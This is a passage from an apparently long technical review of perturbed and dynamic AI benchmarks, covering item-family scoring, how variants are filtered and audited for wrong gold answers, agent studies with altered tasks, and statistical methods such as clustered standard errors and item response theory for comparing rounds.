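| Four runs of each of the four items | 1% | 5% |

The second and third rows both require four right answers, but only the third, which is family pass^1, changes the item. The two scores are equal for B, whose accuracy does not depend on the variant, and far apart for A. A low family pass^1 alone would not prove that a model is sensitive to variants, since B also fails more than half the time.

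Kelly and colleagues define family pass^1 but publish no results for it, though their other figures are precise enough to calculate it for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra got 73 of its 3,264 runs wrong, and 66 of these failures came from 11 items that it failed all six times. It failed one more item five times and two items once each. Its family pass^1 is therefore about 93%, compared with 97.5% for four runs of the same item and 92.4% for all 16 runs. Astra's losses come almost entirely from particular items, and the additional runs lower its score by less than a point.

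Chance affects Astra's family score more at low reasoning effort. Its family pass^4 there is 74.3%, but its family pass^1 must be at least 79%, because Astra fails items 5.1% of the time on average, which can make it fail at most about one family in five. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost family score to items that a model failed in all six runs and half to items that it failed in only some runs.

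A model may get some variants wrong because they are harder, not because it is sensitive to irrelevant changes. Kelly and colleagues describe the variants as controlled surface edits, but some are new questions. In one published family, the seed item asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants use new pictures and ask about third letters, vowels and second consonants. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They failed it in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 failures on the other three items combined. When so many models fail the same item, the most likely explanation is that it is harder or has a doubtful gold answer, although this one passed the team's manual review.

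### How the items were selected

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed item only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs. They applied the same rule to variants, but with seven models, and dropped six seed items because they could not write four variants that met it. They later cut one variant from each family, which was the easiest for the models unless reviewers had flagged another.

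A variant needed only one failure in 28 runs to qualify, so one that each of the seven models gets right 97% of the time would still have a 57% chance of qualifying. But a variant that no panel model failed could not qualify, however natural a rewording it was. The family scores therefore do not estimate how a model would do on random variants, and they are probably lower than such an estimate. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the team had finished collecting items, so their mistakes did not decide which items passed this first filter. But the team used answers from tested models in its later review and in choosing which variant to cut. Models also often fail the same items, so filtering on older models' failures can still lower the scores of newer ones.

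Filtering also affected the human results. Four people answered each candidate seed item without a calculator or other tools, and the team kept only seeds that at least three of them solved. Human accuracy was 80.3% on all 315 candidates and 90.8% on the 136 seeds in the final benchmark. All four people were right on 86 of those 136 seeds.

Nobody tested people on the variants, so there is no human family score. As a rough guide, someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each item right, independently of the others, would get all four right 68% of the time, well below Astra's 93%. The benchmark therefore does not show that the best models are less reliable than people on easy questions in general. Vision may be an exception, since people were most accurate there and models were least accurate.

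### Agents with altered instructions and tools

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file reader or a command line. The grader often checks only the end result, such as whether the right email was sent, so researchers can alter the task and keep the same grader.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, did this with 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers work with software applications. Each task has 12 altered versions. In each version, the researchers changed one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedure, the notes from earlier conversation or the descriptions of the tools. They removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something wrong. Five of the ten models had these scores:

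| Model | APEX-Agents: original | APEX-Agents: altered | Toolathlon: original | Toolathlon: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

All ten models' scores fell on both benchmarks, with the average dropping from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Twenty drops out of twenty are very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of each drop is less certain, because the models attempted each version of a task only once. One more success on the original Toolathlon tasks would raise a model's score on them by 4 points. The 25 Toolathlon tasks are those of the full 79 for which all the runs finished within the computing budget, so they are not a random sample.

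The researchers also read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task and failed on an altered one. In 27 of them, the model never flagged a possible problem. Only 10 of the 30 cases come from APEX-Agents, where scores dropped 41 points over 300 altered runs. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the drop was lost partial credit.

### Reworded requests to email agents

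Wrong procedures and missing facts make a task harder for anyone. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, changed only how users phrase their requests to an email assistant. A language model rewrote the requests in ten styles, and a program imitated the grammar of four varieties of English. GPT-5.4 checked that each rewrite in a new style still asked for the same thing. EnronQA asks questions about an email archive, while ToolTalk and WorkBench require actions. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra include these changes in percentage points:

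| Benchmark | Original score | Direct | Indirect | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnronQA | 92.8% | +0.3 | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| ToolTalk | 52.7% | −2.0 | −22.4 | −13.9 |
| WorkBench | 90.7% | −2.6 | −10.7 | −12.2 |

The direct rewrites serve as a control, because they also went through the rewriting model but have no unusual style. Their effects are small and not significant, so rewriting in itself does not explain the large drops. (Another control was less successful: a plain, concise rewrite lowered the ToolTalk score by 9.0 points.)

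The agents mostly did too little. With formal requests, the agent used no tool on 12.2% of WorkBench tasks, up from 0.4%, and made unwanted changes to the mailbox or other data on 4.8%, down from 8.9%. On ToolTalk, indirect and formal requests led the agent to leave out required actions but did not significantly change the rate of wrong actions.

Whether an omission is a failure depends on the request. Suppose a user who wants an email deleted writes, "I don't think I need Nadia's last message any more." This has the same purpose as "Delete Nadia's last message", but it gives the agent less clear permission to act. An agent that asks before deleting the email has arguably behaved well, but a grader that checks only the final state of the mailbox counts the task as failed.

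### Altered software tasks

SWE-bench gives an agent a project's code and a real bug report or feature request. The agent writes a patch, which must make some of the project's failing tests pass without breaking others that already pass. The same tests can be used to check a transformation of the code. If the transformed code still fails the first group and passes the second before it is patched, the task is probably the same.

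Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, altered the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a version that people have checked. They reworded the bug report, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug. The renaming is consistent, so a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite everywhere. Software translates the agent's patch back into the original names, which lets the original tests grade it. The share of solved tasks changed as follows:

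| Model | Original | Report reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

The researchers then applied all four changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both before and after, which suggests that the drop on the older tasks comes from lost familiarity. This is the right control, but it is small. The model solved only about 19 of the new tasks, so the same proportional drop as on the old tasks would have been only four or five tasks. Familiarity also includes more than memorised solutions. A programmer who knows the web framework Django well would work more slowly if someone renamed all its parts, and knowing Django is a legitimate skill.

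In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 equivalent variants, to separate the effect of altering the code from variation between runs. They used 54 tasks, four models and two *scaffolds*, the programs through which a model reads files and runs commands. The success rate fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the largest drop. Even with 20 runs on each side, the success rate on a single task had to change by about 25 points to be significant.

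They also found that an agent can undo a transformation. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 searched the project's history, saw that the latest change had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version before writing its patch.

### What pairing adds and when the grader must change

Comparing each altered task with its original removes differences between tasks, because both versions have the same goal and grader. The original must also go through any processing that is not part of the alteration. *XYEval* (2026), which adds bad advice from users to SWE-bench tasks, therefore uses a reformatted problem statement without the advice as its baseline. Otherwise, it would count the effect of the reformatting as an effect of the advice.

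Faulty tests remain a problem when original tasks are paired with altered ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that stronger tests lowered the SWE-bench Verified scores of leading agents by about 11 to 17 points, so the original tests had accepted many faulty patches. Altered tasks that reuse those tests will also let faulty patches pass. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging possible faults in a harder set of software tasks. As agents improve, such faults cause a growing share of their remaining failures. A test that rejects good patches lowers the scores on both the original and altered tasks, which can hide a real difference between them.

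An altered task needs a new grader when the alteration removes information the old grader depends on. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 381 SWE-bench tasks to resemble the short requests that real users send to coding agents. Seven models' solve rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second. Rewriting the full text in a casual style had no significant effect, which fits the small effect of rewording bug reports in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Removing the description of the desired behaviour from bug-fix tasks had a larger effect, lowering four models' scores by an average of 8.0 points.

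Some of those failures may be reasonable solutions. Suppose a bug report says that a function crashes on an empty list and should return zero instead. If the shortened request mentions only the crash, an agent might reasonably make the function return a clear error message, which would fail the original test because only zero passes. A fair grader would accept either behaviour, or let the agent ask what the function should return.

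In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues adapted the evaluation for missing information. One task is to calculate how much value an acquisition adds, and the correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The altered version removes the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation. A simulated user supplies the number if the agent asks for it, and the gold answer stays the same. In the published example, the agent didn't ask or look further, and answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097. But the missing number also appears twice in a presentation that the agent could open. A grading rule that required the agent to ask would penalise an agent that found the number there, so the new rule should accept any legitimate way of recovering it.

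## Whether the transformed items are valid and cover what users do

A failure on a variant is evidence about a model only if the variant's gold answer is right and the variant tests the same thing as its seed item. Several teams have audited their own variants and reported fault rates from 0.2% to almost half. These rates are not directly comparable because the audits sampled such different things.

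### What each audit sampled

| Benchmark | Sample | Who checked it | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittlebench | 2,400 variants with typos, split words, merged words or missing small words | GPT-5 | 5 variants (0.2%) |
| Vision-Language Bootstrapping (VLB) | 2,100 variants already accepted by its judge | 20 people, by majority vote | About 4% of image changes and 3% of text changes |
| Humanity's First Exam, before release | 251 families of five items | The benchmark's team | 115 families (46%) |
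| Humanity's First Exam, final version | One failed response for each of 1,492 pairs of model and item | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 3% of wrong answers possibly right |

Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the cases judged in the Brittlebench audit kept all crucial information. GPT-5 made these judgments, which cover only four of the 15 kinds of change. Three experts checked 35 variants for each of these four kinds on each of six benchmarks, 840 in all. GPT-5's judgments matched theirs 94% of the time, which leaves about 50 disagreements. Since GPT-5 found only five faults in the full sample, the experts must have found at least 45 that it missed, or about 5% of the variants they checked.

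The true rate of damaged variants could be even higher. The experts agreed on 89% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71. If almost every variant were sound, 89% agreement would be no better than chance and kappa would be close to zero. For a yes-or-no judgement, these two figures imply that the experts marked roughly 15% to 25% of variants as damaged. But if they had, GPT-5 could not have agreed with them 94% of the time, so the published figures cannot all describe the same judgement. The 99.8% figure is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

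For VLB, Yang and colleagues sampled 100 variants for each of the seven changes on each of three benchmarks. A variant passed if at least 11 of 20 reviewers thought that the answer still held or that the original and edited questions were equivalent. Reviewers did not have to judge whether the added text gave away the answer, as some of VLB's "helpful" descriptions do. The pass rates also apply only to single changes. If faults in images and questions are independent, only about 0.96 × 0.97 = 93% of items with both an edited image and an edited question are sound.

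The 46% for Humanity's First Exam is the share of whole families removed. Kelly and colleagues removed a family if its seed item, or at least two of its four variants, had an ambiguous question or image, a wrong gold answer, a changed task or a problem with automatic grading. If the only fault was in one variant, they removed just that variant. Each removed family had at least one faulty item, so at least 115 of the 1,255 items, or 9%, were faulty. If faults were independent and equally likely in every item, the 46% removal rate would imply that about 26% of items were faulty.

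This rate is high partly because the team kept only items that some model had failed. Suppose that 2% of draft items have a wrong gold answer, which makes a good model fail, and that the model also fails 10% of the rest. Of the items it fails, 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.098), or 17%, have a wrong gold answer. Any benchmark that searches for difficult variants has this problem and needs a stricter review than one that draws variants at random.

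The check of the final version covered only answers that the grader had marked wrong, so it could find correct answers that the grader had rejected, but not wrong gold answers that a model had matched.

### Faulty variants

Sun and colleagues publish two variants that show different faults. The seed item for the first, from TruthfulQA, asks at what age you can vote. Meta Probing Agents (MPA) added an introduction about democratic participation that begins "In the United States". This narrows the question to one country, so the original gold answer is no longer correct. "It depends on the country" is a good answer to the seed item, but the answer to the variant is 18. A judge that checked only whether both questions were about the voting age would miss the problem.

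The second seed item is about the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The rewriting model turned it into a question about how the products of this neutralisation compare with those of other acid-base neutralisations. The new question can have a valid gold answer and still be a poor replacement for the original. Sun and colleagues consider it much more complex, but it is also easier in one respect, because it identifies the reaction as a neutralisation. A model could therefore do better or worse on the new question without any change in its ability to do the original task.

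The model that writes a new question can also give it a wrong gold answer. One MMLU item describes two actions, including leaving a hotel room's iron on for the housekeepers, and asks which are clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards. The rewriting model replaced it with a question about the definition of "moral wrong" in contemporary ethics. The model chose the option about violating a universal law, whereas a human expert chose the one about principles of fairness and justice. Philosophers do not share a single definition, so the expert's correction is doubtful too, and the item should have been discarded.

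Even examples chosen to explain a method can contain faults that are easy to overlook. Sun and colleagues show how each of their 20 transformations changes a school science question about the Sun's effect on the oceans. The gold answer is that the Sun influences the formation of waves. MPA adds a wrong option saying that the Sun affects the ocean's salinity, but this is true, because evaporation leaves salt behind. MPA also rewords the question to ask about the "characteristics of ocean waters", which makes salinity an even better answer. Another transformation adds the option that the Sun generates tides directly. The Sun's gravity does raise tides, although the Moon's effect is larger. A knowledgeable model could choose either option and be marked wrong.

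### How judges fail

The salinity example shows why a rewriting model should not be the only check on its own work. If it mislabels an added option as wrong when writing it, it will probably make the same error when judging it. A different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two models that both default to an American setting, for instance, could both miss the change to the voting question.

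GPT-4o both wrote and rated Brittlebench's paraphrases, although three experts also rated them. About 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's rating matched the experts' rounded average for 83% of the paraphrases, but matching is easy when nearly everything is rated 4 or 5. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the experts' was only 0.45, so GPT-4o was not very good at picking out the weaker paraphrases.

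VLB's results let us estimate how often its judge accepted faulty images and rejected sound ones. Before the judge filtered the images with an added object, people approved only 81% to 84% of them. The judge rejected an average of 0.40 images per item, or about 28% of the images it saw. If 96% of the images it accepted were sound, which is the average for all image changes, then for every 100 images it caught about 14 of the 17 faulty ones but also rejected about 14 sound ones. The filter improved the benchmark, but about half of its rejections were unnecessary.

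Unnecessary rejections matter because they are unlikely to be random. A judge has more reason to reject a large change than a small one, so if the rewriting model retries until the judge approves, the variants most likely to pass are those that barely differ from their seed items. Such variants have high approval rates but offer little protection against memorisation. In the contamination experiments by Sun and colleagues, light edits such as replacing words with synonyms barely improved resistance to contamination. An approval rate is therefore more informative when reported with a measure of how much the accepted variants differ from the originals.

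Some automatic checks also give only weak evidence that altered questions keep their original answers. Romanou and colleagues compared original and altered questions using a model that represents texts as lists of numbers, and found an average similarity of 0.96, where identical texts score 1. But deleting "not" from a long question can reverse the answer while changing very little of the text.

Calculating the gold answer with a program avoids many of these problems, although translating between story and formula can still introduce mistakes. Simple rules also help check rewritten text. In their study of email agents, Chen and colleagues first had a program reject any rewrite that lost a number, username, address or other protected detail. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each remaining rewrite still meant the same thing as the original request.

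People need to check at least a sample of the material that a program cannot solve. Ideally, they should answer a variant before they see its gold answer, since a plausible answer can discourage them from looking for another. When Kelly and colleagues tested people on the seed items, they took a median of 1.5 minutes per answer. At that pace, four answers to each of the 544 final items would take about 54 hours of work, which is reasonable for a benchmark that many companies use. Harder material takes much longer. For example, experts spent 24 minutes per problem on the textbook-based questions by Islam and colleagues.

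A small sample can miss a fairly common fault. If reviewers find no faults in 100 random variants, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence). Reviewers can find more faults by also checking suspicious items, such as those that an uncontaminated model solved only before the transformation, or those that nearly all strong models fail. They should report these results separately from the random sample's, since including them would bias the estimate of the overall fault rate.

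### What wrong gold answers do to scores

If 5% of the items have a wrong gold answer, a model that never makes a mistake scores 95%. If the faults are independent, it is marked correct on all four variants of a family only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. The maximum score for whole families can therefore be much lower than for single items, and a nearly perfect model could have a family score of 80%.

Faults in the variants are not independent if they are inherited from the seed item. An answer-preserving transformation copies the seed item's gold answer, so if that answer is wrong, it is wrong for the whole family. If 5% of the seed items are wrong and the rewriting adds no further faults, a perfect model scores 95% on both single items and families. A template is more likely to reveal an inherited error, because a correct formula will not reproduce a wrong gold answer. The person writing the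 template then has to correct the answer rather than adjust the formula to match it. Seed items need checking even when experts wrote them, as the many corrections to FrontierMath showed.

Inherited errors can also reward memorisation. Suppose that 5% of the questions on a free-response test have wrong gold answers, and a model scores 97% on a paraphrased version of the whole test. It must have given the wrong gold answer to at least 2% of the questions. It might have made the same common mistake as the person who wrote those answers, or it might have memorised them. A model that reasons correctly and has never seen the test would score lower.

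Wrong gold answers hide real differences between models that score near the top of the scale. If two models would score 99% and 97% on a sound benchmark, the second makes three times as many mistakes as the first. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong and neither model happens to match them, the scores drop to about 94% and 92%, and the second model appears to make only about a third more mistakes. This is a particular problem for a method meant to make saturated benchmarks useful again.

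Faults introduced by the transformation are also easy to mistake for brittleness, because they affect only the variants. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 3.2 percentage points under the four kinds of word-level change that Brittlebench's experts checked. Suppose that 5.4% of those variants had lost crucial information, the minimum implied by the experts' disagreements with GPT-5. If Claude's accuracy on them fell from 79% to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, its overall accuracy would fall by 2.9 points. Damaged questions could therefore explain nearly all of Claude's drop, but not all of the 6.2 points that GPT-5 lost under the same changes. Re-scoring both models without the variants that the experts rejected would show how much of each drop is due to brittleness.

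VLB has a similar problem. GPT-4o lost 5.1 points on MMBench when VLB added an object to the images. If 4% of those images no longer fit their gold answers and GPT-4o's correct responses to them were marked wrong, those errors alone could account for about 3.5 points of the drop.

### Many variants, few subjects

Even if every variant is sound, a transformed benchmark may cover very little. GSM-Symbolic's 50 test sets contain 5,000 questions, all made from the same 100 seed items. If those items don't involve reading a timetable, the variants won't test it. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues use the term *content validity* for how well test material represents all the important aspects of what a benchmark is supposed to measure. Adding variants does not improve it if the seed items leave out an important subject.

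Many seed items were not chosen to represent a subject. Bean and colleagues found that 43% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused at least some data from earlier ones, and 39% relied at least partly on material that was easily available. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Transformation can correct some of these limitations, for example by replacing the round numbers in a word problem with realistic prices, but it adds new topics only if the method generates new questions.

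New seed items are expensive. According to Sun and colleagues, the 448 expert-written science questions in GPQA cost more than $120,000 to produce, or about $270 each. A rewriting model can produce another variant for a tiny fraction of that, so developers have a strong incentive to add variants, even where a few new subjects would make the benchmark more useful.

Strict review can also narrow the coverage. Humanity's First Exam began with 23 task categories but lost three (analogies, judgements of probability, and calculations with dates and times) because none of their families passed the filtering. The removals were probably justified, but the final scores do not measure these everyday skills. The remaining items are also not a sample of everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media and kept new items only if they were simple,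 relatable and likely to make a model's failure look shocking. Most items with pictures use images generated by Gemini, which do not cover the full range of real photographs.

### Artificial changes and real requests

A transformation may preserve the answer and still produce text that few people would write. Brittlebench's typos, for example, are far denser than those in most messages. To add irrelevant context, VLB prompted GPT-4V to write a paragraph, the more creative and off-topic the better. One question about the type of environment in a picture follows a paragraph about a bioengineered sofa that sprouts cushions in spring and sheds them in autumn. Yang and colleagues say their changes simulate users who differ in attention and background, including talkative teachers and easily distracted children, but they did not compare the results with anything such users had written.

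Paraphrases by a language model may have the opposite problem and be too tidy, which could help explain why GPT-4o's paraphrases barely affected most of the models in Brittlebench. In contrast, Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiuding Sun, Chantal Shaib and Byron Wallace in which instructions paraphrased by people consistently lowered performance. The two results come from different models and tasks, and the people reworded instructions rather than questions. A direct test would have people and a language model paraphrase the same questions, then compare how models score on each set.

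In the study of email agents, Chen and colleagues took more care to make their rewrites varied and natural. For most styles, a model wrote six versions of each request with different framings, and the software gave priority to versions with the least-used openings. For four of the styles, they also checked whether a person would plausibly type the text, though a plausible request may still be rare. Plausibility is also difficult to judge, and when two of the researchers independently labelled 120 rewrites, they always agreed on whether the meaning was the same but agreed on whether the text seemed human in only 80% of cases.

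Chen and colleagues also describe their dialect results as synthetic stress tests, not samples of how individuals write. A program inserted grammatical features documented for Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English at the highest density it allowed. Real speakers use these features selectively, depending on the audience and the subject. The agents' failures show that such grammar can cause problems, but we can't infer from the size of the drop in performance how much worse the assistant would work for someone in Lagos or Singapore.

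RealSWE's shortened software tasks are closer to real use than tasks changed with typos or synonyms. They leave out details, as real requests do, and these omissions lowered scores. But RealSWE's requests are still imitations, so we cannot use them to measure how well scores on artificially changed tasks predict a model's performance on real requests.

Researchers could check whether artificial variants reflect what users write by collecting requests from people who all want the same task done, then testing models on both sets. They would also need to know how common each kind of wording is. Suppose heavy typos lower accuracy by 8 points but occur in 1% of requests, while missing details lower it by 5 points and occur in 30%. Heavy typos then reduce average accuracy by 0.08 points and missing details by 1.5. A benchmark that gave both changes equal weight would make typos look like the bigger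 problem.

The recommendations of Bean and colleagues imply that a claim about robustness should specify which changes it covers and which it leaves out. Researchers should report results separately for different abilities, such as coping with typos and ignoring a distracting paragraph. They should also verify the quality of the generated items and check that failures do not come from an unrelated requirement, such as a particular answer format. When they reuse an old dataset, they should report its known weaknesses, explain what they changed and compare the results on both versions.

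A claim about users also needs *ecological validity*: the test must be relevant to the setting in which people use the model. Brittlebench can support the claim that GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, loses about 9 points on six multiple-choice tests with heavy typos, subject to the doubts about damaged questions. To claim that GPT-5 handles people's writing badly, researchers would need a representative sample of that writing, or evidence that models that do worse on the artificial variants also do worse on real requests.

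## Comparing scores across rounds

Suppose one model scores 80% on a dynamic benchmark in spring and another scores 84% in autumn. The second model may be better, the autumn items may be easier or contain fewer mistakes, or the difference may be due to chance. If better checking cut the share of wrong gold answers from 5% to 1%, that alone would raise the score by about three points. The stability criterion from Chen and colleagues covers changes in complexity but not in error rates.

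### Rankings that change

An easier round should raise every model's score, and transforming the questions can also change how models rank. When Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models on each Brittlebench task before and after a perturbation, a single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases.

A ranking changes if any two models swap places, which can easily happen by chance. Six models form five neighbouring pairs. If each pair independently had an 18% chance of swapping, at least one would swap in 63% of cases. A pair has that chance if the better model comes out ahead in 90% of tests, because two tests then disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Coming out ahead that often takes only a small true lead, about 1.3 standard errors.

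Romanou and colleagues did not estimate how many swaps chance would produce, but their published averages suggest that close scores explain many of the swaps. Without solved examples in the prompt, the six models average 81.5%, 78.5%, 75.7%, 66.4%, 64.7% and 43.5% on the unchanged questions. Ranked by average, the models stay in the same order under 9 of the 15 perturbations, and only one neighbouring pair swaps under each of the other six. In four of those six, the pair is Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B, which start 1.7 points apart.

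Some of the changes are too large to be explained this way. The rank correlation between the original and perturbed results averages 0.91 for spaces around punctuation but only 0.63 to 0.67 for quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. With six models, one swap between neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.94, and a fall from first place to fourth gives 0.66. With quotation marks, Qwen3-8B lost 16.5 points on average and the smaller Qwen3-4B lost only 7.2, so the smaller model overtook it. The 63% therefore includes both real differences in robustness and many swaps between nearly tied models.

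### Sampling error with item families

If a round has 500 unrelated items and a model gets about 80% of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two such rounds has a standard error of 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points. A change must exceed about 5 points, twice that standard error, to be statistically significant, so the four-point difference between spring and autumn could be due to chance.

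The uncertainty is greater if the 500 items are five variants each of 100 seed items, since variants add less information than unrelated items. With *n* items in families of size *m*, and a correlation of *r* between results in the same family, the equivalent number of independent items is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

For a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 147. The standard error rises to 3.3 points for one score and 4.7 points for the difference between two rounds with different seed items.

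Using the same seed items in both rounds can reduce the uncertainty, because evaluators can pair the results seed by seed. The table compares four designs:

| Two rounds of 500 items | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated items | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Five variants each of 100 seeds, with new seeds in the second round | 4.7 points | 9.1 points |
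| Same 100 seeds, one model tested twice | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Same 100 seeds, a different model in each round | 3.5 points | 6.8 points |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates on the seeds. Pairing helps less here because the models do poorly on different seeds. For one unchanged model, a four-point increase would be significant, but it would show that the second set of variants was easier.

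Pairing also helps when evaluators compare variants with their seed items. Under the same assumptions, the difference between a model's scores on the 100 seeds and the 500 variants has a standard error of 5.2 points if evaluators treat them as separate tests, and 2.8 points if they pair each seed with its variants. All these figures measure only sampling error. Pairing cannot correct for harder wording or wrong gold answers in one of the rounds.

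The correlation of 0.6 is an example, and real values vary widely. Brittlebench attributes about half of the variance for most open-weight models to differences between variants, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found correlations of only 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. At those values, the paper's 544 items, grouped in families of four, give about as much precision as 340 to 430 independent items.

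Ignoring the families can make results look far more precise than they are. Miller (2024) tested this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The standard error was 1.62 points when the calculation grouped translations of the same problem, but 0.86 when it treated all 2,500 questions as unrelated. Kelly and colleagues use a simple remedy, which is to resample whole families when estimating uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for paraphrases and cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

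Pairing two leading models' scores on the same items can determine whether the difference between them is significant. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 5.5 points on the exam's strictest score, which requires 16 correct answers per family. Their 95% intervals are ±4.3 and ±5.2 points. If the models had taken separate tests, the lead would be 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant. But they answered the same items, and if their family scores have a correlation of 0.5, the lead is 2.2 standard errors, which is significant. Wang therefore warns that one error bar per model is generally not enough to compare all the models on a leaderboard.

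Variation between runs adds further noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Re-testing models and repeating items

The most direct way to compare a new model with an old one is to test both on the new round. If the spring model scores 83% on the autumn items, most of the autumn model's apparent lead disappears. Evaluators should re-test several old models, since a single model may be unusually good or bad at the new variants.

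This works only while the old models are available. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the seven models used to select variants for *Humanity's First Exam*. Google withdrew it before the final tests and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, had to leave it out. An outside evaluator who missed the redirection could have recorded the newer model's score under the old name. Models with downloadable weights are safer long-term references because evaluators can keep their own copies.

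Benchmark developers can also repeat some items unchanged in every round. These *anchor items* allow comparison between rounds even if no model is tested in both. Suppose the spring model gets 75% on the anchors and 80% on the other items, while the autumn model gets 80% on the anchors and 79% on the rest. The anchor scores suggest that the autumn model is better and that the new items are harder. Adjusting scores for such a difference in difficulty is called *equating*. Equating needs many anchors. Even with 200 of them, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers, the five-point gain has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance.

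Repeated items are also the most likely to leak. If the autumn model has memorised the anchors, its score on them rises, and the new items look harder than they are. Equating then wrongly raises the model's overall score to compensate. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) describes a related problem in exams that give each person different questions. If such an exam is repeated, it must draw broadly on its pool of items to stay trustworthy. A benchmark could similarly rotate its anchors, with each round sharing some items with the one before.

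Evaluators can rebuild an old round exactly and test a new model on it if they keep the random seed and the version of the generator that made the round. This works well for templates and puzzle generators. If a language model rewrote the items, keeping its prompt and settings is not enough, because the developer may change or withdraw the model. The benchmark's maintainers should therefore save the items and the grading program. They should also keep the random seed for a future round secret.

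### Difficulty and ability on one scale

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty β correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on items of difficulty 0 and a 62% chance on items of difficulty 0.5. A better model, with an ability of 1.5, has a 73% chance on the harder items. If the first model is tested in the easier round and the second in the harder one, both score 73%, but comparing their abilities correctly ranks the second model higher.

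Comparing scores across rounds requires a link between the rounds. The formula depends only on θ − β, the model's ability minus the item's difficulty, so adding 0.5 to every model's ability and every item's difficulty in one round changes none of the predictions. If two rounds have no items or models in common, there is no way to tell from the data whether scores rose because the models were better or because the items were easier. Repeating items or re-testing models provides the link, which is unnecessary if the developers already know how difficult the new items are.

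Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *LiveXiv*, use this theory to reduce the cost of re-testing. Their benchmark asks questions about figures and tables in scientific papers, and its first version has 16,328 questions from 250 papers. New versions use new questions, so the link comes from old models that take the new version. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the Rasch model to all earlier results.
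2. Choose a few questions from the previous version, ranging from easy to hard. For each one, select the old model whose chance of answering correctly is closest to 50%, because its result is the most informative about questions of that difficulty.
3. Test those old models, and all the new ones, on the new version.
4. Fit the Rasch model again and predict the scores of the old models that did not take the new version.

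To test the method, Shabtay and colleagues compared its predictions with actual scores for up to 19 models. Re-testing three to five old models was generally enough to predict the others' overall accuracy and the ranking, and it cut re-testing by about 75% to 85%. Predictions for individual scientific fields were less accurate because they are based on fewer questions. The method can also estimate a score for a model that its developer has withdrawn.

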